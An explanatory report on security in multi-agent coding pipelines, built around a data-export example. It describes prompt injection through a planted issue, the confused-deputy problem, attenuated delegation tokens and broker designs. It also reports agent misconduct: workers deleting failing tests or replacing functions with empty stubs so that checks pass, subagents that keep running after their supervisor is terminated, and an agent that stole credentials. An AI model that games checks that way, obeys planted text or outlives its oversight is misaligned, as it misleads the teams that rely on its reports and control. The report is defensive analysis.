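# Security and Delegated Trust in Multi-Agent Software Development Pipelines

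## What is a multi-agent software pipeline, and what does one agent trust another with?

A multi-agent software pipeline is a group of AI agents, each with its own role, that together turn a request into a released program. One agent plans the work, others write the code, another reviews it, and another merges and releases it. Human teams have long divided work in much the same way, and the agents mostly use tools built for those teams. But agents can run the whole pipeline with little human review, and each agent acts on what the previous one passes on. A mistake or an attack at an early stage can therefore reach the released software even if no one attacks the later stages.

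This kind of reliance is an old concern in computing. Ken Thompson pointed out in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that anyone who runs a compiled program also relies on the compilers and tools that produced it, which they usually cannot inspect. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to AI agents in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*. They argue that once one agent's output becomes another's input, the trustworthiness of the final program may depend on the whole chain, not just on any single agent. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no measurements.

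### Agents, repositories and releases

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot edit a file or run a test. An agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, and the program around the model is its harness. In the loop that *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes, the harness gives the model the current state of the task, executes any tool calls in the model's output and returns the results, until the task counts as complete. The harness also selects which files and rules enter the model's limited context and determines which actions need a person's confirmation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it, according to the product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). For security, a limit that the harness enforces is stronger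 than one that appears only in the model's instructions, because it applies whatever the model writes, and the model may not follow its instructions.

The agents work on a repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history. A branch is a separate line of that history, where changes do not yet affect the main version. Merging adds the changes on one branch to another, and a pull request is a proposal to do this. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a pull request gathers the description, line-by-line differences, review comments and automated check results in one place.

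Continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment (CI/CD) automates much of the rest. It takes source code through stages that *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024) lists as build, test, package and deploy, the last of which puts the new version into service. This report uses "build system" for the CI/CD machinery and "pipeline" for the longer route from request to release.

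### The running example: a data-export feature

Suppose a company runs a web application and keeps a public issue tracker, where anyone can report a fault or ask for a change. A user files an issue asking for a button that downloads their own records. The requester has no rights over the repository. A company developer assigns the issue to the planner, and the agents do the remaining work.

| Agent | Reads | Writes | May do |
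|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The issue and its comments; the project's documentation | A list of tasks, each with the expected result | Assign tasks to coders |
| Coder | One task; the source code; output from tests and other tools | Code and tests on its own branch; a pull request with a description | Run commands and install packages in its workspace; open pull requests |
| Reviewer | The task; the pull request; results of the automated checks | Comments and a verdict | Approve a change or send it back |
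| Integration agent | Approved pull requests; the verdicts; the main branch | The merged code, including any conflicts it has resolved | Merge into the main branch; start the release |

Real systems draw these lines differently, but the notation in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) fits any of them. A system is a set of agents S = {a₁, …, aₙ}. Each agent aᵢ has a role rᵢ, a set of permitted tools Tᵢ and a trust boundary Bᵢ, which specifies which other agents may send it messages. In the example, the coder's boundary contains the planner and the reviewer, and the integration agent's contains only the reviewer.

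The requester is in none of these boundaries, and only the planner receives the requester's own words. But the planner's tasks restate the request, the coder carries out those tasks, and the reviewer judges the code against them. The issue can therefore influence agents that the requester cannot address. If it influences all four, it can reach every agent's tools, T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ T₃ ∪ T₄, including the release tool.

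### Three things an agent may take on trust

Delegated trust means relying on another agent's output, or using authority received from it, without an independent check. It covers three separate matters, any one of which can go wrong in the export feature while the other two are in order.

One thing an agent trusts is that another agent's messages are true. Suppose the planner wrongly writes in a task that another part of the application already checks that users see only their own records. The coder then builds an export with no access check. According to Pranav V and colleagues, such an assumption is harmless while the design is still under discussion, but it matters once someone writes code that relies on it and later agents treat it as settled. They add that ChatDev and MetaGPT, two research frameworks in which agents with different roles build software together, pass intermediate outputs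 to later agents with limited checking of what those outputs mean.

An agent also trusts that the sender had the right to ask. A task to let support staff export any customer's records may accurately describe what somebody wants, even if that person isn't entitled to it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) treats it as a key risk that agents may accept instructions or summaries from other agents without verifying their authority. Proving that the planner sent the task settles only part of the question, because the planner has no authority of its own to decide who sees customer data. Any right to ask must come from the developer who assigned the issue or from someone above them.

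An agent may also trust that an earlier stage has already checked the work. The integration agent merges a pull request because it has an approval, but the coder may have changed the code since then, or the reviewer may have relied on tests that the coder wrote. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software-security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a passing test suite gives no independent assurance if the same agent produced both the tests and the code. Agents can even rely on each other in a circle, where the coder leaves the access question to the reviewer, the reviewer relies on the tests, and the tests are based on the coder's own reading of the task.

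The harm an unchecked assumption can do depends on who reviews the work next. Pranav V and colleagues consider the same patch, which fixes a failing test, in two settings. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it will probably catch a fault, but if an agent commits it without review, a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the software fails in use. A careful team should therefore ask for more evidence before letting an agent commit the patch without review.

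### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Now suppose the requester has added a passage to the issue, worded as an instruction to the software, that every export should also go to an outside address. A developer who noticed it would ignore it as an order from a stranger, but the planner may write it into a task as another requirement. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

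Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they don't separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this weakness with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can close that flaw completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. Training and formatting can make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in data, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

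Writers don't always draw the line between direct and indirect injection in the same place. David C calls an injection indirect when the attacker has no direct access to the AI system, which makes the planted issue indirect. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which proposes a defence for coding agents, counts attacker-controlled text as direct when it is in the task description and indirect when it arrives through a tool's output. By that definition, the planted issue is direct if the harness pastes it into the task and indirect if the planner fetches it with a tool, although the consequences for the export feature are the same.

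The hand-off to the coder matters more for a pipeline, because the coder never sees the suspicious passage. It receives a task in the planner's usual format, from a sender it is supposed to obey. OWASP describes this as a compromised context in one agent becoming instructions for the next, and advises teams to treat one agent's output as untrusted input to another, even when they own both agents. A filter that looks for suspicious wording may find nothing by the second hand-off.

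Injection lets an outsider's text steer an agent, but the damage comes from the authority the agent already holds. The standard term for a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority is a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. A user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user could not have done this alone. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it meant to use for which file.

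The integration agent is in the same position, because the team has given it a right to merge and release that the requester lacks. If the outside address is still in the code after planning, coding and review, the integration agent uses the team's authority to release what the requester wanted. Ordinary permission settings do not prevent this, since the agent is allowed to merge. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) states more generally that static permissions do not distinguish an action that a developer requested from one that malicious content triggered.

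Hardy's compiler could be fixed, because its designers could make it specify which authority applied to which file. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit the damage rather than count on a cure. He quotes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the example, the requester has no rights over the repository, so under a strict reading of the rule, a planner that has read the issue should have none either, nor should any agent that works from its tasks. Somebody with authority over the repository would have to step in before the feature could ship. That may well be the right answer, but it gives up some of the automation that the pipeline was for.

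### Four starting positions for harm

An ordinary attack on a build system changes the built program without changing its source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, classifies these build threats separately from threats to the source. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. Gazzillo's *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* makes a related distinction between program code, which ends up in the product, and pipeline code, which automates building, testing and deployment. The paper concerns attackers who alter pipeline code. AI agents can carry out such attacks too. HackerBot-Claw, an autonomous agent, stole credentials from well-known repositories by submitting pull requests with modified build configuration.

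Harm through a pipeline's own agents typically takes another route. The agents change the program code through the official process, and the build system builds what the repository contains, so every record of the build can be accurate even when the code is harmful. SLSA has controls for source code, such as review by two people, but it does not currently address reviewers who are tricked into approving bad code or who approve without looking. The agents can also edit build scripts, so a change to the repository can alter the build process too. Where the harm begins still makes a large difference, and there are four possible starting positions.

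An outsider can only submit text. Outsiders include the requester, anyone who can comment on an issue, and anyone who writes documentation or a web page that a coder may consult. An ordinary attacker has to get altered code to run in the build system, but an outsider only needs an agent to read the text and make the alterations. *AgentBouncer* also considers attackers who supply a tool that behaves differently from its description, or a malicious script that an agent runs by accident. These attackers start with more than text, and their methods are closer to a conventional supply-chain attack.

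The malicious user is authorised to give the pipeline work. In the example, this would be a dishonest developer on the team, who can assign any task and needs no injection, because the planner is supposed to follow the developer's instructions. Insider attacks also happen without agents; SLSA cites a contractor with repository access who pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to himself. But an insider working by hand acts under their own permissions and, usually, their own name. Through the pipeline, the same person may use permissions that only the agents hold, and may influence both the coder and the reviewer. SLSA warns about a similar pattern, in which one actor controls several accounts, including robot accounts. It suggests barring such accounts from contributing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviews when they do. A multi-agent pipeline cannot adopt the first remedy,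 because its agents have to write and review code.

An attacker who controls an agent, whether through injected text, altered instructions, a malicious tool or the model itself, is already inside the pipeline, and how much damage they can do depends on the agent's role and tools. *Aegis OS* (2026), a proposed runtime for coding agents, assumes such a compromise, so it treats the model behind any agent as untrusted and relies only on the operating system's kernel and its own enforcement program. The nearest conventional case is a compromised build server, which is easier to check. A build should in principle give the same output from the same source, so a team can repeat it elsewhere and compare the results. But many different programs would satisfy a request for data export, and two sound coding agents would rarely write the same one, so a difference between their versions doesn't show that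 either agent is compromised.

The erring agent has no attacker behind it. *Aegis OS* gives two examples: parallel agents that overwrite each other's edits to a shared file, and an agent that breaks the syntax of dozens of modules during a speculative reorganisation of the code. OWASP adds agents that touch files outside the requested change, and agents that get the automated checks to pass by deleting a failing test. Chandramouli and colleagues distinguish attacks from defects like these, which legitimate actors introduce through carelessness. Defences that look for stolen credentials or a tampered build would not detect them. In the export example, the coder might delete the one test that checks whether users can download each other's records, because it fails. An injected instruction could lead to the same deletion, and the reviewer would see the same pull request either way.

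## How do the agents hand work to one another?

Agents hand work to one another through five main channels: they send messages, write in shared documents, commit code to branches, leave built files for later stages, and give verdicts. Most pipelines combine several of these. The channel matters for security because it limits what even a careful receiving agent can check.

| Channel | In the export feature | The receiver can check | The receiver must take on trust |
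|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The planner's task for the coder | Who sent it; whether it has the right format | That it restates the issue faithfully and leaves nothing out |
| Shared document or memory | Project notes on where the application checks access | Who edited it, if the project keeps a history; whether the code agrees with it | That the entry was true and is still true |
| Branch and pull request | The export code | Every changed line; whether the code compiles and passes its tests | The coder's reasons; that the tests cover what matters |
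| Build artefact or cache | The packaged application; stored copies of libraries | Whether the file has changed since someone recorded its fingerprint | That the build used the reviewed source |
| Verdict | The reviewer's approval | Who gave it, and for which version | What the reviewer read, and how carefully |

### Messages and shared documents

A new agent often gets most of what it knows about its task from a direct message. In Claude Code, the main agent can start a subagent, a second agent with its own context, to do one job. According to Anthropic's documentation, the subagent does not normally see the conversation or the files that the main agent has read. It works from a message written by the main agent, usually along with the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the repository's state. When it finishes, it returns only its final report to the main agent. OpenAI's *Subagents*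 describes a similar feature in the company's coding tool, Codex, which can run several subagents in parallel, wait for all of them and combine their results in one response.

The harness can verify who sent such a message, but not whether its contents can be trusted. Claude Code delivers a subagent's report under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates the harness's output or mentions certain permission settings, and marks what it finds. But Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't remove anything or determine whether the content is malicious. Like any filter for suspicious wording, it would miss a planted instruction that the planner has already reworded as a task.

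Other checks on messages also concern their form. In Claude Code's experimental feature for teams of agents, each agent has a mailbox file. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the harness checks the format of every entry and discards any that don't fit. Codex can require each agent in a batch to return a result with fixed fields, and it records an error for any agent that stops without reporting. These checks help the receiver detect missing or incomplete results, but a complete result can still be false.

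A shared document can also influence agents that its writer never addressed. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, with a folder of notes called the Field Guide. The agents alone maintain the folder, and the only constraint is a limit on its length. The harness inserts the folder's index into every agent's context at the start. The notes are meant to help later agents avoid problems that earlier ones have already met. A false entry, whether mistaken or planted, would reach every agent that starts afterwards in the same way, and those agents would not have seen the evidence behind it.

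Links between documents and code make some of this checkable. In Cursor's system, agents record design decisions in shared documents. Any code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. A coder can confirm that the decision exists and read the reasons for it. The compiler cannot check whether the decision was sound or whether the agent that made it had the authority to do so.

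### Code, builds and verdicts

A branch gives the receiver more to check than any of the other four channels. A reviewer can read every changed line and run the tests without relying on the coder's description. Git, the usual system for storing a project's history, identifies each commit (a saved set of changes) by a value calculated from its contents. An integration agent can use that value to confirm that it has the exact version the reviewer approved.

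The code does not show why the coder wrote it that way, so agents also leave comments that other agents act on. Lin describes a rule that lets an agent change core code outside its assignment if it leaves a comment explaining why. The change stops dependent code from compiling, and each agent that encounters an error reads the comment and adapts its own part. The compiler reliably exposes the change, but the agents accept the reason for it without verification, even though it comes from an agent working outside its assignment.

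A build artefact is a file that a build produces, such as the packaged application. If the build system records the file's fingerprint, a short value calculated from its contents, a later stage can detect any change made after that. To check whether the build used the reviewed source, the later stage needs provenance from the build system or a second build to compare. Jobs may also reuse files from a cache, which stores the files of earlier jobs to save time. A job typically takes a cached file because its label matches, so it relies on whichever job wrote the file. This weakness contributed to the attack on Cline, another coding tool.

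A verdict contains the least information of all, and its meaning depends on how the harness produced it. In a Claude Code team, an agent working in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead agent for approval. According to Anthropic, the harness approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so the approval does not reflect the lead's judgement of the plan. The agent's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. For a firmer check, teams can attach a program that runs when an agent marks a task complete and can refuse the completion.

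### Early research designs

Research frameworks from 2023 already combined these channels in different ways. *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Both follow the waterfall model, in which design, coding and testing come in a fixed order. MetaGPT adds standard operating procedures modelled on those of human teams. Its agents pass written documents from one to the next, and only the first agent receives the user's request. ChatDev's agents hand over work through conversations in pairs, and all of them receive the request.

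AgentVerse, a general framework that can also write software, has no fixed roles. It recruits agents to suit each request, and they discuss the work as a group over several rounds. Wang and colleagues compare this to agile development, in which teams form flexibly and revise their work as they go. Like ChatDev, AgentVerse gives every agent the user's request.

Which agents see the original request affects how well a pipeline can catch mistakes and resist attacks. In MetaGPT, only the first agent sees it, so if that agent drops a requirement, later agents can't check the request and find the omission. ChatDev's agents can compare the design with the request, but a malicious request also reaches each of them directly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, MetaGPT resisted malicious users better than the other two, and they think this is probably because its later agents don't see the request. The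 export pipeline is like MetaGPT in this respect because only its planner reads the issue.

### Cursor's planners and workers

These frameworks typically build a small new program from a short description. By 2026, developers were giving groups of agents much larger jobs, and much of the design effort went into keeping the agents from interfering with one another. Cursor has described its attempts in two posts. Both are the company's own accounts of its technology, and outsiders have checked only small parts of them.

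*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post by Lin, describes how Cursor began with agents of equal status that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task. But agents held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected any write based on an outdated version. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the whole project.

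Giving the agents separate roles solved most of this. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers, Cursor's name for coders, each completed one task and pushed the result to a shared branch without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor used this design to build a web browser from scratch, and the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week.

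The result was impressive but rough. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a short post named after Lin's, Willison (2026) notes that when Cursor announced the project, its automated checks were failing and its repository had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, he built the browser and found that it displayed pages legibly, with obvious glitches. This is a useful warning for anyone receiving such a hand-off, because the number of lines and commits did not show whether the code would build.

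Cursor's first version of this design also had an integrator, an agent for controlling quality and resolving conflicts. Cursor dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved, and Lin wrote that the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. He later told Willison that most commits had no conflicts because the harness divided the work well.

Resolving a conflict requires a worker to stop and absorb another agent's context. In his later post, Lin revised his earlier view, reporting that workers are bad at this and tend to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor therefore gave conflicts to a neutral agent. It also separated the roles completely, so planners write no code and workers do no planning.

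The scale of the work may explain the change of mind. The browser agents peaked at roughly 1,000 commits an hour. When Cursor used the old system with the model Grok 4.5 to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, the agents produced 68,000 commits in about two hours and more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused the run. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours on the same task with the same model. Across four combinations of models, the new runs passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old runs. But Cursor had changed many things at once, including the version control system, the design documents and the handling of oversized files, so the comparison supports the new design as a whole and can't show how much the neutral agent contributed.

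### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a job with a much more exact target, which was to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust without changing what the program did. Sumner supervised the agents alone, and they finished in 11 days. He used about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop that starts agents and passes work between them. The figures are Sumner's own. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents ran on, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

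In a typical loop, one agent wrote the code, at least two reviewers looked for reasons it was wrong, and another agent applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the first agent's reasoning. To coordinate the work, Sumner and the agents wrote two shared documents before the port began. One was a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns, and the other was a table recording how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Agents reviewed both documents and Sumner read them himself. This was worthwhile because a mistake in either could have spread to any of the 1,448 files.

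The branch caused trouble two minutes into the full run, when agents sharing one working copy set aside, restored and discarded uncommitted changes without regard to one another. The disk had no room for a copy per agent, so Sumner divided the work among four copies with 16 agents each and told the agents not to use the commands responsible. An instruction was enough for that problem, but when the agents later ran tests that could exhaust the machine's resources, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and used the operating system to limit their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

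The workflow also had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. It ran the compiler once per component, saved the errors to a file and shared them out among the agents. Some agents made errors disappear by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, and a pipeline that treated successful compilation as proof that the work was finished would have accepted it. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

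The finished port passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks, on all six platforms. It still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a hand-off between stages. An agent had used a placeholder for the size of a storage block, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but the placeholder stayed. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

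### What specialisation buys and what it costs

Lin thinks small contexts, more than parallel work, allow a large group of agents to function. A single agent on a long job has to keep the overall goal and the current detail in the same context, and tends to lose track of one or the other. A planner that never writes code keeps its context free of detail, and a worker can use all of its context for one narrow task. Anthropic recommends subagents for a similar reason: they keep test output and search results out of the main agent's context.

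Separate roles also let a team choose a different model for each. In January, Cursor found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. In the later experiment, rebuilding SQLite cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, but $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. Lin reports similar quality, and explains that once a strong planner has removed the ambiguity, cheaper models only have to follow its instructions. This saves money but leaves the workers with little basis for questioning a task that is wrong or malicious.

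The most direct drawback is lost context. Claude Code's two built-in subagents for exploring code and preparing plans skip the project's standing instructions, which makes them faster and cheaper. Any rule in those instructions that they must follow during research therefore has to be restated in the task. For example, an agent researching the export feature could miss the company's rule that users may see only their own records if that rule is written in the standing instructions. Claude Code also offers a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. This avoids the initial loss of context, but the fork no longer has the benefit of a small context, and it inherits any planted instruction already in the conversation.

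Summaries also lose information on the way back. Suppose the coder's test output includes a warning that the export returned another user's records, but the coder reports only that all the tests passed. The planner cannot tell from the report whether there was a warning. More information can be lost with each layer of subagents, because each layer reports a summary to the one above. By default, Claude Code subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers deep, while Codex allows only one layer. Claude Code keeps subagents' transcripts for 30 days by default, so a person can still look up the detail, but the receiving agent ordinarily works from the report.

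Running agents in parallel causes merge conflicts and costs more, and not every job justifies it. Anthropic advises against agent teams for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies, and recommends a single session or subagents instead. Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely support subagents, but long unattended runs may still be the exception. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. That study predates the systems described here, so the share may well have fallen.

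### The merge step

Whoever combines the agents' parallel work tends to need the widest permissions in the pipeline. A coder needs write access to only one branch, while an integration agent has to write to the main branch, from which the company builds its releases, and edit any file in which two changes conflict. In many projects a merge also starts automated jobs that hold the credentials for publishing the software.

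Resolving a conflict also means writing code. Suppose one coder reorganises the function that checks access while another builds the export on the old version. The integration agent must reconcile the two by writing code that neither coder wrote. If the merge follows the approval, the reviewer hasn't seen that code. An error or attack introduced during integration comes after most of the checks.

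Without an integration agent, the workers themselves hold this authority. When Cursor dropped its integrator, hundreds of workers pushed to the same branch and resolved their own conflicts, so each needed permission to change it. A compromised worker could then alter the shared code directly. In Cursor's later system, one neutral agent again resolves the conflicts. Lin describes its only goal as being impartial and efficient. Impartiality protects one worker's changes from another's, but an impartial merge would preserve harmful changes as well as sound ones. Where changes don't conflict, a team needs no agent for this step, because an ordinary merge queue can test approved changes and merge them in turn.

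In the Bun port, agents committed to a separate branch, and Sumner merged it into the main one after the full test suite had passed and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. He read much of the new code beside the old, but the change added more than a million lines, so he also relied on the reviewing agents and checked that they were catching discrepancies. He did not release the rewrite at the same time, because he was confident enough to commit to it but not yet to publish it. About five weeks later, Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation in July, when Bun's latest regular release was still written in Zig.

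## What permissions travel with a delegated task?

The integration agent needs permission to merge code, and other agents need permission to run their commands. In the export feature, that permission comes originally from the developer who assigned the issue. By the time a coder installs a package or pushes a commit, the request has passed through at least one other agent, and the system that carries out the command may receive only a valid credential.

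A coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a subagent. The subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The credential is genuine but doesn't show whether the user authorised this particular action, so the link to the user's approval can be lost even when every agent behaves well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem.

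### What a subagent inherits

Coding tools differ in how they set a new subagent's permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permissions, with some extra tool restrictions. The exploration and planning subagents cannot use the file-editing tools, while the general-purpose subagent gets every tool available to subagents. A general-purpose subagent that only has to rename a button may therefore start with much of the parent conversation's authority.

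*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that subagents in OpenCode, by contrast, inherit only their parent's deny rules and by default cannot start subagents of their own. *AuthorityLens* (2026) audited one OpenCode configuration and found that a subagent created from the standard building mode could still edit files and run shell commands. It lost the rights to delegate further and to update the task list, losses that limit its control over the workflow more than its ability to change the project.

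A subagent that inherits only its parent's denials can have more freedom than the parent. In the audited configuration, the main agent had to ask before reading an environment file, where projects often keep passwords and keys, but the subagent for exploring code could read one without asking. The subagent probably didn't inherit the requirement to ask because it isn't a denial.

### Bearer credentials and narrower tokens

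A bearer credential works for whoever presents it. If the planner passes its bearer credential for the repository to the coder unchanged, the coder can do everything in the repository that the planner can, and so can anyone who copies the credential from the coder's workspace. The theft of a publishing credential can be very damaging for the same reason.

A safer token covers only the delegated task, works only for the agent it was issued to, and expires soon. The system that receives the token also checks the identity of the agent presenting it, so a stolen copy doesn't work for anyone else. The short lifetime reduces how long anyone can misuse the token, including the agent it was issued to.

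The limit on what the token covers follows the rule of attenuation, under which each act of delegation may narrow permissions but never widen them. Let C₀ be the set of actions that the developer authorises for the export feature, where each action pairs an operation with a resource, such as "write to the export branch". If the planner receives C₁ and gives the coder C₂, the rule requires

C₂ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀.

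However long the chain becomes, no agent in it can receive a permission that the developer did not grant. For the export feature, the sets might be:

- C₀ = {read the issue, read the source code, write to the export branch, run the tests, open a pull request, merge the pull request}
- C₁ = {read the issue, read the source code, write to the export branch, run the tests, open a pull request}
- C₂ = {read the source code, write to the export branch, run the tests, open a pull request}

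If text planted in the issue causes the planner to tell the coder to merge its own code, the merge will fail because the planner has no merge permission to pass on. The developer gave that permission directly to the integration agent. But the planner can delegate only permissions it holds, so it needs write access to the export branch even though it writes no code. A team could avoid giving the planner this access by having the authorisation system issue the coder's token directly from the developer's grant.

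Attenuation also limits an attacker who influences all four agents to the actions in C₀, rather than all the agents' tools. Those actions still include merging the export feature.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes one way to enforce the rule. Each delegating agent signs the token it passes on, and a request for wider authority is malformed, so no policy can approve it. Each time the verifier checks a token, it follows the chain back to the original grant without relying on earlier results. At every step, it confirms that the signature is valid, that the permissions have not widened and that nobody has revoked the token. Separate rules set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a chain can be.

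Revocation has to reach every agent in the chain because subagents can outlive the agent that started them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which subagents keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervising agent. It recommends passing the interruption down to the subagents and checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a hand-off or a delay.

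Existing standards provide only part of this. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user, has an extension that can record each party in a chain of delegation. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain does not narrow the permissions passed along it. A list of permitted actions also does not account for how an agent might combine them. Suppose a coder is allowed to read sample customer records for testing and to use the network to download packages. Each permission is reasonable, but together they may let the coder send the records elsewhere, and the subset rule does not prevent this.

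Most proposals for multi-step delegation now call for keeping a record of the chain, narrowing authority at each step and tying that authority to a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as still an intuition shared by a small number of early sources rather than a settled consensus.

### What common frameworks confine by default

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examine how far widely used frameworks meet this standard. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it. They derive eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token used elsewhere, an injected instruction that leads an agent to gain or use permissions beyond its task, and a compromised subagent with broader authority than its task needs.

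| Requirement | In the export pipeline | Threats addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | The coder's token leads back to the developer who assigned the issue | Confused deputy; compromised subagent |
| Attenuation | The coder receives no permission that the planner lacks | Confused deputy; excess permissions; compromised subagent |
| Credentials tied to their holder | The coder's token fails when another program presents it | Stolen token |
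| Short lifetimes | The coder's token expires soon after the task should end | Stolen token; excess permissions |
| Rotation of keys and secrets | The system regularly replaces the agents' long-term keys | Stolen token |
| Revocation | Cancelling the planner's token quickly cancels the coder's as well | Confused deputy; compromised subagent |
| Tamper-evident audit log | The team can trace every push and merge to a chain of delegation | All four, after the event |
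| Enforcement outside the model | A separate program decides whether the coder may push | All four |

The last requirement matters most, because a hijacked model that controls access can grant it. To show what happens without any of these protections, Dantuluri and Sundi built a simple runtime that gave one broad bearer credential to every agent and let the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, as expected from the runtime's design, but they argue that this design reflects common practice.

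They then looked at LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building systems of agents, and at the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, none of the three frameworks met any of the eight requirements. MCP met some, at least partly. Under its July 2026 authorisation specification, each token works only with a particular server, and the server checks the token without relying on the client's model. But MCP has no way to narrow authority as one agent delegates to another.

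The evidence behind these results is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. MCP's ratings for rotation, revocation and auditing also differ between two of the paper's tables, so the individual ratings are best read as judgements. The main finding about the three frameworks is more certain, since none of them claims to be an authorisation system and developers can add their own controls. Mellafe Zuvic's independent audit, which the paper cites, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

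Deployed MCP servers may be less secure than the MCP specification suggests. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. A team that connects its agents to such a server gets none of the protection the specification describes.

### A broker between agents and tools

To meet all eight requirements, Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. To delegate the export task, the planner presents its token to the broker. The broker confirms that the token belongs to the planner and then issues a new one with narrower permissions, a short lifetime and a link to the coder's identity. The coder presents this new token with every tool call. Before allowing the call, the broker checks the token's signature, the coder's identity, the permissions and whether the token has been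 revoked, without using a model to decide. It also logs the chain of delegation.

The broker blocked the four attacks that had succeeded against the simple runtime. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, as Dantuluri and Sundi had expected. The protection is therefore only as strong as the system that verifies the agents' identities. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call.

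Dantuluri and Sundi also measured how many actions a compromised subagent could reach, running 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. The subagent could reach all 8,100 every time with a bearer credential, compared with a mean of 1.5 with the broker.

This reduction is weak evidence about real projects, because 1.5 was just the average size of the tasks in the simulation. A coder building the export feature needs many more actions than that. The more useful result is that the subagent's reach depended only on its task. A compromised agent with a bearer credential gains more power whenever the company connects another tool or database, but with the broker it gains nothing unless someone includes the new resource in its task.

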